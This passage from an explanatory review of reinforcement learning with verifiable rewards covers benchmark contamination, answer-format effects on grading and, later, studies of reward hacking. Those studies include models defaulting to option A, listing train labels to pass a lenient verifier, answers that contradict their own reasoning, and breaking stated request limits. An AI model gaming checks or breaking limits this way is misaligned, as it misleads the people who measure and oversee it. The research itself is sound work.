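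Wu and colleagues see this recovery as a sign of recall, but unfamiliar markers can also make a model worse at solving new problems. On AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 6.9% over 16 attempts without the template and 3.5% with it. The template interferes with recall too. When the model was given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, adding the template cut its score from 53.6% to 20.2%, perhaps because the marker that closes the user's message makes the model less likely to finish the question. Learning to handle the template could therefore restore both sound methods and recall, and the total score doesn't show how much of the gain comes from each.

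### Arithmetic the model cannot have seen

If spurious rewards work by triggering recall, they should fail on problems that nobody has published. Wu and colleagues therefore wrote a program that combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, using the four basic operations. The resulting benchmark, RandomCalculation, has 20 sets of 1,000 expressions, with between 1 and 20 steps. One five-step problem is

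$$45^2 - \frac{94}{6}\Big/\left(\frac{76}{4}\Big/\frac{19}{5} - 35^3\right) + 81^2$$

The answer is about 8586.000365. A model rarely gets every decimal place right, so a right-or-wrong reward would almost always be zero. Wu and colleagues used a graded reward instead:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

Here, a is the model's answer, b is the correct one, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An answer of 8586 would earn a reward of 0.9998, while 8500, which is 1% too low, would earn 0.495. The results are average rewards, so they measure how close the answers were, not how many were exactly right.

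Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on five-step and ten-step problems, using 700 for training and 300 for testing each time. With correct rewards, its performance rose steadily and passed the original model's best-of-16 score, which counts only the best of 16 attempts at each problem. Random rewards, and rewards for matching a common wrong answer, produced at most small, unstable gains, which were smaller on the ten-step problems. Inverted rewards, which are higher for worse answers, quickly destroyed the model's performance. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct improved only with correct rewards, and it never passed its own best-of-16 score.

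The gain from correct rewards cannot come from recall of these problems. It is good evidence that RLVR can improve a skill, in this case carrying out a long calculation accurately, and not just help the model retrieve stored answers.

### What else changed besides contamination

Qwen's mathematical strength may still explain its gains on MATH-500. Wu and colleagues rule this out because random rewards failed on RandomCalculation, but the two benchmarks test different skills. A MATH-500 problem requires the model to choose a method, while a random expression specifies every operation and mainly tests precision. A habit that helps on MATH-500, such as writing the solution as code, may be of little use on RandomCalculation when the code isn't run. The comparison between rewards is also uneven, since the correct reward gave partial credit and the random one was all or nothing.

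For their second argument, Wu and colleagues used ROUGE-L to measure how much the model's answers before and after training overlapped. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. After training with random rewards, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and about 0.25 on RandomCalculation. They interpret the high overlap on MATH-500 as retrieval of memorised solutions. However, the overlap there was almost as high with correct rewards, at 0.56, and two answers to an arithmetic problem can differ in many more places because they contain long decimals. An average over all problems is also weak evidence about the ones the model newly solved.

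However, in other experiments, random rewards also raised scores on problems that the models do not appear to have memorised. *Mirage or Method?* reports results on the Operation section of KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning problems designed to depend little on prior knowledge. Even when given the first 80% of each problem, Qwen2.5-7B completed none of them exactly. Yet random rewards raised its score from 27.2% to 53.6%, and correct rewards raised it to 82.4%. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct gained 8.8 points with random rewards and 15.6 with correct ones.

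Some of Qwen's gain may again be recovery from a low starting score. Rewarding format alone added 10 points, and before a separate training run, the model's most common answer out of 16 was already right on 46% of the problems. But such recovery is not recall of test answers, so the result is still evidence that contamination isn't necessary for these gains. Mao and colleagues provide further evidence, having found gains from random rewards with OLMo-2 on newly generated word problems.

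*Mirage or Method?* proposes instead that spurious rewards help when the model is already good at the task, as measured by pass@k. These rewards did little for either model on KOR-Bench's Puzzle and Cipher sections, where both started below 10%. Low initial ability could also explain, without reference to memorisation, why random rewards failed on ten-step arithmetic.

### Looking for recall inside the model

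In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues looked for a mechanism of recall. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that Shao and colleagues had trained on spurious rewards. As training on incorrect rewards progressed, the perplexity of the correct MATH-500 answers fell, meaning they became easier for the model to predict from the problem. The perplexity of the full text, including the problem, rose. Both perplexities rose in Llama and OLMo models. On LiveMathBench, the correct answers remained hard for Qwen to predict.

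Yan and colleagues call this the "Perplexity Paradox" and argue that the model was learning to go directly from a familiar problem to its stored answer, which made it worse at predicting ordinary text. The fall in the answers' perplexity is better evidence of recall than the rise in perplexity of the text as a whole, because the latter also occurred in models that showed no sign of recall.

To find where the change occurred, Yan and colleagues used path patching, which meant copying the trained model's internal activations into the base model one layer at a time and measuring how much of the trained model's accuracy returned. Copying the feed-forward parts of a layer, often described as the model's store of facts, restored more accuracy than copying the attention parts, which move information between tokens. Recovery stayed high up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. They concluded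 that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall and that later layers, especially 21 and 22, adapt the model's internal representation to the result. However, recovery was also high in earlier layers, so path patching alone does not single out layers 18 to 20.

They then tested those layers by putting the base model's feed-forward weights back into the trained model. For this test they used problems that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, which they treated as leaked.

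| Condition | MATH-500 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 98% | 88% |
| Layers 18–20 reset | 86% | 72% |
| Layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |
| Base model | 78% | 50% |

Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on Minerva. The reset had almost no effect on problems the model had solved both before and after training. The layers therefore contribute to the gain but do not produce it alone. When Yan and colleagues kept the trained weights only in layers 18 to 22, the model scored 46% on the Minerva problems, below the base model.

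Selecting problems by whether they improved is a weak test of leakage, since a problem can go from wrong to right for many reasons. The base model scored 78% on MATH-500 problems it had supposedly failed, which suggests that some of those failures came from chance or the test conditions. Resetting the supposed recall layers also hurt performance on Minerva, even though Qwen2.5-Math-7B restored almost none of that benchmark's problems in the audit by Wu and colleagues. Either the audit missed memorised solutions, or these layers do something more general than recall.

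Yan and colleagues tested the layers more directly by steering. They selected ten neurons in a layer, partly because the neurons' outputs favoured the correct answer, and strengthened or weakened their signals as the model wrote. At layer 18, weakening the signals lowered accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks by 3.8 points, and strengthening them raised it by 4.4 points. Steering had no consistent effect on a benchmark without leakage.

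A later version of the intervention weakened 50 neurons only when a detector at layer 19 flagged a problem as probably memorised. The detector flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 problems that had gone from wrong to right, and with the intervention the model failed 19 of the 128. That figure, about 15%, is the closest to a direct estimate of how many gains depended on recall, but it is rough because weakening 50 neurons may leave much of the recall intact or may damage sound reasoning. The detector flagged nothing on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so the neurons were never weakened there and the unchanged scores don't show that weakening them is harmless.

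Even in this account, recall does not explain every gain. Training slightly improved the model's results on LiveMathBench, and the improvements came on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues attribute this to better formatting and to abilities the model already had. They found weaker signs of the mechanism in Qwen3-8B and none in the Llama and OLMo models they tested.

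Recall probably accounts for some of the gain from spurious rewards on MATH-500, but nobody has shown that it accounts for most of it, and similar gains can occur without recall. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Wu and colleagues make. These training experiments used only open models with at most 8 billion parameters.

### Recall when the rewards are correct

A correct reward can directly strengthen a model's recall of memorised answers, because recalling the answer to a training problem earns full reward. Whether this happens depends partly on how much of the training set the model has already seen. A random reward can strengthen recall only through a side effect of training.

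Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, studied this by planting test problems in the training data. They continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the test questions from GSM8K and from MBPP, a set of short Python problems. The contaminated versions scored higher at first, but their advantage had almost vanished by the end of pretraining.

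Training on separate, clean problems restored the contaminated models' advantage. After GRPO, they scored about 2 to 4 points higher than the clean models on the leaked benchmarks. SFT usually produced a larger gap. A model can therefore appear to have forgotten leaked problems and still benefit from them once RLVR begins, even when the rewards are accurate and the RLVR training set contains no test problems. The gap after GRPO is close to the limit of what the experiment could detect. For scores near 50% on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, the 95% margin of error on such a difference is almost 4 points, before allowing for variation between training runs.

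GRPO also gave the contaminated models a lead, though a smaller one, on GSMPlus, which consists of altered GSM8K questions, and on HumanEval, a different set of Python problems. SFT gave them almost no lead. Kocyigit and Yildirim suggest that GRPO turned some of the leaked material into more general skill. However, GSMPlus is not a fully independent test, because remembering the solution to an original question may help with the altered one.

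Reinforcement learning can also make memorisation harder to detect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained models on benchmark questions with SFT and then trained them with GRPO. After GRPO, every detection method tested was worse at distinguishing the questions used in training from those that were not. Similarly, in Wu and colleagues' tests, the Qwen3-14B base model could restore 43.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while the finished model, after all its later training, could restore only 7.4%.

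Newer base models vary widely in how much they have memorised. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* used a stricter test on four models from 2026. Each model received a few solved examples and one test question, then kept writing past its answer. The test counted a leak only if the model reproduced another test question and its reference answer in full, with no part of either in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0.8%. None of the four reproduced any of MATH-500, though this test can miss problems that a model has memorised but does not write out. Researchers who measure RLVR on a public benchmark therefore need to audit the specific base model they use before training makes the leaks harder to find.

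## How much of the gain is only a change in answer format?

A trained model can score higher than its base model while giving the same answers if it has learned to write them where the grading program extracts them. This can raise its score even if it doesn't recall memorized answers or reason any better.

### One answer, two marks

In the example of the runner's average speed, both models gave the correct answer, B. An extractor that read only the LaTeX box missed the base model's answer, so the question counted as an improvement.

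Lyu separates such improvements from real ones by marking the same outputs twice. One extractor, h, comes from public evaluation code. The other, ω, is Lyu's own, and it accepts a clearly stated answer either in the box or in the text. Each extractor gives a gain:

$$g_{rep} = \text{acc}(\text{trained}, h) - \text{acc}(\text{base}, h), \qquad g_{fix} = \text{acc}(\text{trained}, \omega) - \text{acc}(\text{base}, \omega)$$

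$$\text{format share} = \frac{g_{rep} - g_{fix}}{g_{rep}}$$

Here acc is a model's accuracy under a given extractor, g_rep is the reported gain, and g_fix is the gain when the fixed extractor ω marks both models. The format share is the fraction of the reported gain that disappears when ω marks both. The runner question is one of 500 from ARC-Challenge, a science test, where the format share is (30.6 − 9.8)/30.6, or 68%.

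Other public extractors gave very different gains on the same 1,000 outputs:

| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain from training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | The last box | +30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | The last box | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | A box or a stated answer | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | The last box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals | A line such as "Answer: B" | −1.8 |

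Even 9.8 points probably overstates the gain that isn't due to format. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's outputs and in 7 of the trained model's. In 43 of those 56, the Qwen2.5-Math extractor found the correct letter, usually because the model had written out the whole option on its own line. Counting those 43 raises the base model's accuracy from 78.4% to 87.0%, about a point below the trained model's, so almost all of the gain on this test may have come from the change in format.

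### The result across four pairs of models

Lyu applied the method to four pairs of base and trained models from SimpleRL, a public collection of models trained with RLVR on mathematics. Two of the trained models started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one from Qwen2.5-7B and one from Mistral-7B. The tests were ARC-Challenge, MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version with up to ten options). Researchers often treat gains on such tests as a sign that training on mathematics improves reasoning in general.

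Each model answered up to 500 questions per test under two prompts, one of which asked for the final letter in a box. A comparison is one pair of models on one test, with one prompt and one public extractor. Lyu kept the 46 comparisons in which the public extractor showed a clear gain and the fixed extractor could read enough of both models' answers. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the fixed extractor. The format share, calculated from the summed gains, is 82% (95% interval 77% to 87%).

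Training made the models more likely to put their answers in a box. Among the outputs that the fixed extractor could read, the share containing a box rose from 29.5% for the base models to 66.9% for the trained models. When the prompt asked for a box, the share of the gain due to format fell only from 86% to 79%, because the trained models still followed the request more often than the base models did.

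The choice of comparisons affects the share but not the main finding, which is that training on mathematics did little for these models' answers on other subjects. If Lyu had kept every comparison with a reported gain or loss, the share would have been 75%. Over all 100 comparisons that the fixed extractor could read, the average gain was only 7.5 points as reported and 1.6 after re-marking.

Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, so its rules could have produced the result. As a check, two language models from Anthropic read 2,720 of the responses without knowing which model had written them or what the correct answer was, and a third settled disagreements. Their readings gave a format share of 77%. They agreed with the fixed extractor 98.6% of the time when it had found an answer. They also often found answers that the extractor had missed, and those answers were correct more often for the trained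 models. The sample was too small to show whether the difference between 77% and 82% is due to chance, and no person has checked the readings.

### When the share is close to zero

On free-form mathematics, the same method shows almost no gain from format. In GSM8K and MATH-500, the base and trained models both put 96% to 97% of their readable answers in a box. In the comparisons with a clear gain, the average gain was 9.7 points with the extractors that read the box and 9.6 with the fixed extractor. The trained models gave more correct answers on the kind of problem they had trained on, though re-marking cannot show whether they reasoned out the answers or remembered them.

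The share was also close to zero, at 2.1%, for Qwen2.5-32B and a version of it trained with a different recipe called DAPO. The base model already used a box in 99.2% of its answers when the prompt asked for one, so training could barely raise that rate. Lyu had said in advance that a share below 40% for this pair would limit the main result to models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. One pair cannot show whether size, the training recipe or the base model caused the difference.

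Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, tested whether a model's familiarity with the answer format affects the gain. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with the same method but two answer formats. Its score rose by 69.1 points when it had to write its answer after four hash signs, and by 6.9 points when it had to use a box. The model already knew how to use the box, so it started with a much higher score with that format. SmolLM2, a small model that was not initially good at either format, gained about 30 points with both.

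In the main hash-sign run, the strict score rose from 11.1% to 75.4%, a gain of 64.3 points. With a lenient extractor, which used the last number in the text if it found no hash signs, the gain was only 4.6 points. Two people also judged a sample of the answers without being told which model had written them. Their judgements gave an estimated real gain of 2 to 5 points, but the sampling error was large enough that the model could have become less accurate. Even with that error, the judgements showed that the strict score overstated the gain by at least 34 points.

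### How far the 82% extends

Lyu's percentage comes from applying the public extractors to new outputs, so it does not measure how much of developers' published gains came from format. For example, the SimpleRL developers report that training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MMLU score by 18.6 points. Lyu generated outputs from the same base and trained models with a prompt that asked for a boxed answer. On those outputs, the gain was 31.8 points with a box-only extractor and 3.8 with the fixed one, while the Qwen2.5-Math extractor gave a loss of 12.2. The developers used a different prompt and settings, so none of these figures shows how much of the 18.6 points came from a change in format.

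The share of the gain due to answer format also depends on the extractor. It was about 85% with the two extractors that read only boxed answers, but 56% with the Qwen2.5-Math extractor. All four pairs come from one family of releases, and the three Qwen pairs account for nearly all of the reported gain.

The fixed extractor also fails on some answer formats. In a pilot on Llama-3.1-8B, training shifted answers into formats the extractor could not parse, and measured accuracy fell by 19 points. Among the answers the extractor could parse, the trained model was slightly more accurate than the base model, at 75.5% against 73.8%.

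Another pilot shows that the format share can miss gains that don't come from better reasoning. With a different prompt, the format share for one Qwen2.5-Math-7B pair on MMLU fell from over 80% to 31%. 45% of the base model's outputs contained no readable answer, compared with 24% of the trained model's. Among outputs with a readable answer, accuracy was about the same (55.8% for the base model and 56.7% for the trained model), so most of the remaining gain came from the trained model giving a readable answer more often.

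### What training changes inside the model

Marking answers can show that a model's format has changed, but not why. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for the cause in the internal activity of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to something recognisable. Separate autoencoders would number their features differently, so the researchers trained one on activity from the base model and all the later checkpoints together, which let them follow the same feature through 600 steps of GRPO.

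Only about ten features changed substantially in the layer studied most, which is near the model's output. The features that strengthened responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of LaTeX formulas, paragraph breaks and the beginnings of new steps. Those that weakened responded to the people, objects and units in a problem or to connecting phrases. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

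To test whether the strengthened features caused the higher score, Du and colleagues steered the base model by adding the features' directions to its activity. They marked the answers in two ways. Strict marking required a correct answer inside the wrapper used in training (a pair of answer tags or a LaTeX box), while lenient marking required only a correct answer.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers in the wrapper |
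|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Base with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After RLVR | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy times the share of answers in the wrapper. If training had changed only the wrapper, strict accuracy would have risen to about 0.275 × 0.533, or 15%, which accounts for most of the rise to the trained model's 17.5%. Steering at the best strength produced about the same improvement, but doubling that strength reduced strict accuracy to zero. The confidence intervals imply a test of 120 problems, so the steered model's lead over the trained one is only two problems and could be chance, as could the small differences in lenient accuracy.

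The learned answer format carried over to other problems more readily than any improvement in the answers themselves. A model trained on GSM8K gained 13 points on MATH-500 under strict marking but only 3 under lenient marking.

Steering applies a constant push, which can change how a model formats its answers but cannot easily make it calculate better. Du and colleagues identified another set of features that the trained model needed for calculation. Removing them lowered its lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than a point. Boosting the arithmetic features in the base model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that training had added in that experiment.

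### Which improvements are real?

Du and colleagues also examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered incorrectly before training and correctly after it. The base model solved all 29 at least once in 64 attempts, and on average 23.5% of its attempts were correct. Training therefore sharpened the model, making correct answers it could already produce more likely. However, GSM8K is easy for a model specialised in mathematics, so this result is weak evidence about problems at the edge of the model's ability.

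Longer training produced a larger gain. Progress in the 600-step run had levelled off because the learning rate was falling towards zero. Du and colleagues restarted from that point and trained for 2,000 more steps at a constant rate. Lenient accuracy reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the base model in the same test, and 98.3% of answers were now in the wrapper. The wrapper alone cannot account for this gain of 10.8 points. But if this test also used 120 problems, as the percentages suggest, the gain is 13 problems, and the margin of error on a simple comparison is about 12 points, slightly more than the gain.

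Few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples in the prompt, is another way to separate format from ability, because it can show a model how to present an answer without changing its weights. In Du and colleagues' comparison, examples raised a base model's GSM8K accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost the 76.0% that the trained model reached without them. On MATH-500, a harder test, examples raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, well short of the trained model's 61.4%. Training therefore added little beyond what a better prompt could supply on GSM8K, but considerably more on MATH-500.

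### Starting scores that are too low

A base model's score can be too low for reasons other than the extractor, such as the chat template that Wu and colleagues tested. Chandak and colleagues took seven widely discussed reinforcement learning papers and compared the base model scores they reported with official figures or standardised evaluations. In most of the papers, the reported score was well below the official or standardised one, and in several cases even the trained model scored lower than that.

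Besides format and parsing, Chandak and colleagues list several possible causes of low baseline scores, including an unsuitable sampling temperature, a low limit on answer length, and a lack of solved examples in the prompt. Correcting any of these could raise the score without training. However, they compared published figures and did not retest the models. A better set-up might also have raised the trained models' scores, so subtracting the official baseline from a published final score can understate the gain.

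The prompt alone can change a score by as much as some training runs do. In a blog post about Spurious Rewards, their work on random rewards, Shao and colleagues replaced the usual instructions to Qwen2.5-Math-7B with meaningless placeholder text (lorem ipsum). The model scored 19.4 points higher on MATH-500 than it did with Qwen's default prompt. Training it with a reward for format alone had raised its score by less, 13.8 points. The placeholder text contained no mathematics and the weights stayed the same, so the model must already have been able to give the additional correct answers. The post does not explain why the text helped.

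Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched systematically for irrelevant prompts. They had a language model write prompts that didn't mention the task, kept those that scored best on training examples, and had the model vary them. On seven benchmarks, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% with the resulting prompts and 59.8% when told to think step by step. For the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, the ordinary instruction was slightly better. The results show that testing with a single prompt can seriously underestimate a base model, even one with 27 billion parameters. They don't show that irrelevant text usually helps, because these prompts were selected for their high scores.

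Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tried to remove such differences by adapting every model to the test before comparing them. They trained each model with reinforcement learning, first on one problem with a known answer and then on the test questions themselves, where they rewarded answers that matched the model's most common one. Before this adaptation, models that other researchers had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored an average of 27 points higher than it did, but afterward the lead almost disappeared. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage, which suggests that they had learned something the adaptation could not quickly teach.

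The adaptation is itself a form of reinforcement learning and can make correct answers more frequent as well as fix their format. The result therefore shows that a base model can catch up using very little information about the correct answers, but it doesn't show that the original 27 points came entirely from format.

### When a learned format is useful

Learning a format is an improvement for users whose software has to find the answer. If a program reads only the box, it can't use an answer written anywhere else, however good the reasoning. A model that reliably finishes its work and states an answer is also more useful than one that often doesn't. The strict score measures what these users need.

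The same gain becomes a measurement error when researchers present it as better reasoning. A person would learn the same thing from both answers about the runner. Researchers can detect this error without further training by marking the stored outputs again with a second extractor. Lyu recommends that they also report how many of the base model's answers their extractor can parse.

A learned format can also make a model worse at following instructions. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to put answers in a box, then asked it to write them after four hash signs. The model did so 95% of the time before training. After training, the rate rose slightly in one of five runs but fell to between 21% and 60% in the other four, where the model used the box in nearly all the failures. Accuracy was almost unchanged when either format was accepted, so a person might not notice the problem,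 but software expecting the hash signs would fail.

Sometimes the model used the requested format but put the wrong answer in it. Chang and colleagues used MATH-500 to test a model trained to write its answers after hash signs. In 67 of its 500 responses, the correct answer was in a box and a wrong one followed the hash signs. In one of these, the model worked out −50 and then reported 50. Formats don't always conflict in this way. OLMo-2-7B already followed requests for the data formats JSON and XML over 97% of the time, and training on one barely affected its use of the other.

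In one of Du and colleagues' longer runs, a format habit combined with a shortcut. The model's answers to its training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9, little more than a number in answer tags, while its reward stayed high. It still wrote solutions of normal length for new problems. Du and colleagues describe the short answers as reward hacking. The verifier checked only the tagged number, so the model lost no reward by leaving out the working on problems it had practised many times and may have memorised.

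## What happens when a shortcut earns full reward during training?

A verifier that checks only the final answer can give full reward to a response that skips the reasoning. In Du and colleagues' run, for example, responses shrank to little more than a number. Other researchers have deliberately set up situations where a known shortcut earns full reward, so they can measure how often the model takes it.

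### When the right answer is always A

Mishra and colleagues trained ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on questions whose correct option was always A. Another language model wrote the wrong options to resemble common mistakes, so they were hard to rule out at a glance. The reward depended on the chosen letter and correct formatting, not on the quality of the reasoning.

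After ordinary training with shuffled answer options, Llama 3.1-8B scored 82% on test questions whose options were also shuffled, and it chose A 26% of the time. After training in which A was always correct, it scored 31% on the same test and chose A 94% of the time. Always choosing A would score about 25%. The model scored about 6 points more than that and chose another letter in 6% of its answers, so those answers were almost always right. It had probably kept much of its ability to solve the problems.

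The larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy and rarely defaulted to A, possibly because they could already solve most of the questions. If a model solves 98% of them, always choosing A raises its reward by only 2 percentage points, and 85% of groups of eight rollouts contain only correct answers, so they provide no training signal. For a model that solves 82%, only 20% of groups are all correct. Mishra and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they note that size alone does not predict which models resist the shortcut.

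The training schedule probably made the shortcut more attractive than usual. The models first gave only a letter, then a letter followed by reasoning, and in the last stage reasoning followed by a letter. In the first two stages, a model could not use written reasoning to choose its answer, but choosing A still earned full reward. The schedule did not cause the bias by itself, because the comparison models went through the same stages without learning to favour A. But from the start, most RLVR lets a model reason before it answers, and models might adopt the shortcut less often under those conditions.

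### Right reasoning, wrong letter

In one response, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that one drink cost $2 more than another, then chose option A, which said 3. Mishra and colleagues counted such cases by checking whether the reasoning ended with the correct number and, separately, by having a language model judge whether the reasoning supported the correct answer. Training Llama 3.1-8B on questions where A was always correct raised the rate of these cases from 0.5% to 16% by the number check and from 2% to 29% by the judge.

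The judge is less reliable for weak models. It flagged 31% of Gemma 3 1B's answers even after training with shuffled options, slightly more than after training with A always correct. The number check flagged 6% and 10%, respectively.

The early stages may also have contributed to this split between reasoning and choice, since they trained the models to pick a letter before writing any reasoning. But Bottman and Oblomkov found something similar in models trained without such stages. Before reinforcement learning, they fitted a simple classifier to a model's internal activity to separate logic puzzles with valid conclusions from those with invalid ones. They then applied the same classifier to ten models that had ended up answering "valid" for nearly every puzzle. Given one puzzle of each kind, it still ranked the valid one higher 92% to 99% of the time, so the models still represented the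 distinction internally even though their answers no longer reflected it.

### Spread and retraining

The preference for A also appeared on questions unrelated to mathematics. Mishra and colleagues tested the models on 50 MMLU questions, ten from each of five subjects. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on 24% to 32% of them after training with shuffled options, and on 72% to 80% after training in which A was always correct. In one run, Qwen2.5-3B's rate rose from 34% to 82%.

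They also asked the models to choose between a harmful and an honest way to earn a living. The biased Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the harmful option in 84% of 50 samples when it was listed as A, and never when it was listed as B. The model had learned to prefer a position almost regardless of the options' content. However, the test used only one question, and most of the larger models almost never chose the harmful option.

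Mishra and colleagues trained the biased models for another 200 steps with shuffled options to see whether this would undo the bias. On the mathematics test, the rate at which the judge found correct reasoning with a wrong choice fell from 66% to under 1% for Qwen2.5-3B, but only from 43% to 25% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 29% to 11% for Llama 3.1-8B.

Recovery was worse outside mathematics. Two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the MMLU questions, no less often than before the clean training. With 50 questions, the margin of error is about 10 points, so these runs may have improved or worsened slightly, but their rates were still far above the comparison models' 24% to 32%. A developer who tested only mathematics could wrongly conclude that a model had lost the habit.

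Groups in which every answer is the same may explain part of the slow recovery. If a model chooses A 99% of the time on every question, 92% of groups of eight contain only A, so they give no signal about correctness even when A is wrong. Clean data can therefore take a long time to remove a shortcut that the model almost always uses. Training for more than 200 steps might have helped. The confound was also as strong as possible. With a weaker link between position and correctness, the shortcut would fail on some training questions.

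### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

Always putting the answer at A is an artificial flaw in the data. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a flaw in the verifier that could easily arise by accident. Their tasks describe a set of trains, label each one eastbound or westbound, and ask for a general rule that explains the labels. Suppose train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. A model can instead repeat the labels from the question, answering that train 0 goes east and train 1 goes west. A verifier accepts this answer if it only checks that every listed train gets the right label.

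Helff and colleagues detected the shortcut by checking each answer again on an equivalent task, in which the trains and cars had new names but the same colours and other properties. The rule about red cars still works on the renamed task, but the list of labels fails because it refers to trains by their old names. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the original check and failed the renamed one. Some shortcuts were plain lists, while others looked like rules but mentioned individual cars by name.

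The benchmark has 1,000 tasks, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. The table shows some of the results for models that were trained with RLVR, or that Helff and colleagues presumed were.

| Model | Hardest tasks solved with a real rule | Shortcuts on the hardest 250 tasks | Shortcuts on all 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
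| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |

A lenient verifier would rank these models very differently. It would give GPT-5-nano 77% on the hardest tasks and GPT-5 50%, although GPT-5-nano found a real rule in only 3% of those tasks.

Shortcuts became more common as the tasks became harder, and more than 90% of them occurred in the harder half of the benchmark. GPT-5-nano produced almost three quarters of the total, but GPT-5-mini showed the same pattern. With more computation for reasoning, GPT-5-mini used more shortcuts but also found more real rules. Difficulty alone did not lead to shortcuts, since at low effort GPT-5-mini failed most of the hardest tasks without ever listing labels. It may have needed the extra reasoning to find that a list would fit.

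Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or three Ministral models, and they attribute the difference to RLVR. This comparison is weak evidence, because the models differ in many other ways and OpenAI has not published how it trained them. OLMo-3 went through RLVR and also produced no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1, which had more of the same training, produced 13. That result is consistent with the claim, but the number is small.

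A training experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on these tasks twice for about 500 steps, once with the lenient verifier and once with the renamed check. In the lenient run, the two checks gave similar rewards until about step 250. Then the lenient reward kept rising while the reward under the renamed check levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero. The runs differed only in the verifier, so the lenient verifier very probably caused the shortcuts, although this was a single pair of runs.

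*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports a similar result for tasks where the true reward is known exactly. Training on a verifier that was too lenient lowered the true reward in every replication run.

The model may have been using the shortcut long before the sudden change at step 250. If a shortcut starts in 1 of every 1,000 rollouts and its odds double every 25 steps, it appears in only 6% of rollouts at step 150 but half of them at step 250. A reward curve therefore cannot show whether training created a shortcut or made an existing one common enough to notice.

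### Does training create violations or amplify old ones?

One prediction is that RLVR neither removes nor amplifies shortcuts. When training penalises drift from the original model, the ideal solution raises the probability of every accepted answer to a question by the same factor. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts should therefore keep its original share of the accepted answers.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found something similar in code. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 short Python tasks, rewarding programs that passed the original tests, about three per task. A second set of runs used about 100 additional tests per task instead. In the runs with the original tests, about 15% of rewarded programs failed the additional tests. That share hardly changed over 400 steps, and the model already made most of the recurring errors before this training.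 On new problems, the two sets of runs differed by 0.2 points, and Zhang could rule out that the weaker tests lowered the score by more than about 0.75 points.

The reward did favour wrong programs on some tasks. In about 12% of the groups with a passing program, all the positive advantage went to programs that failed the additional tests. A detailed audit found that only about half of the rewarded programs that failed these tests were wrong. Most of the rest failed because of faults in the additional tests or time limits. Zhang found no growth in two other model families either, including in runs of 800 steps, though a small rise in one of them could have gone unnoticed. All three models had at most 1.5 billion parameters.

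Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, found large increases in rule-breaking on tasks where breaking a rule could earn more reward than any permitted approach. The instructions stated a limit, such as how many requests the model could make to an outside service, and the model could complete every task within that limit. Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO on the reward alone and counted attempts that broke a limit.

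| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
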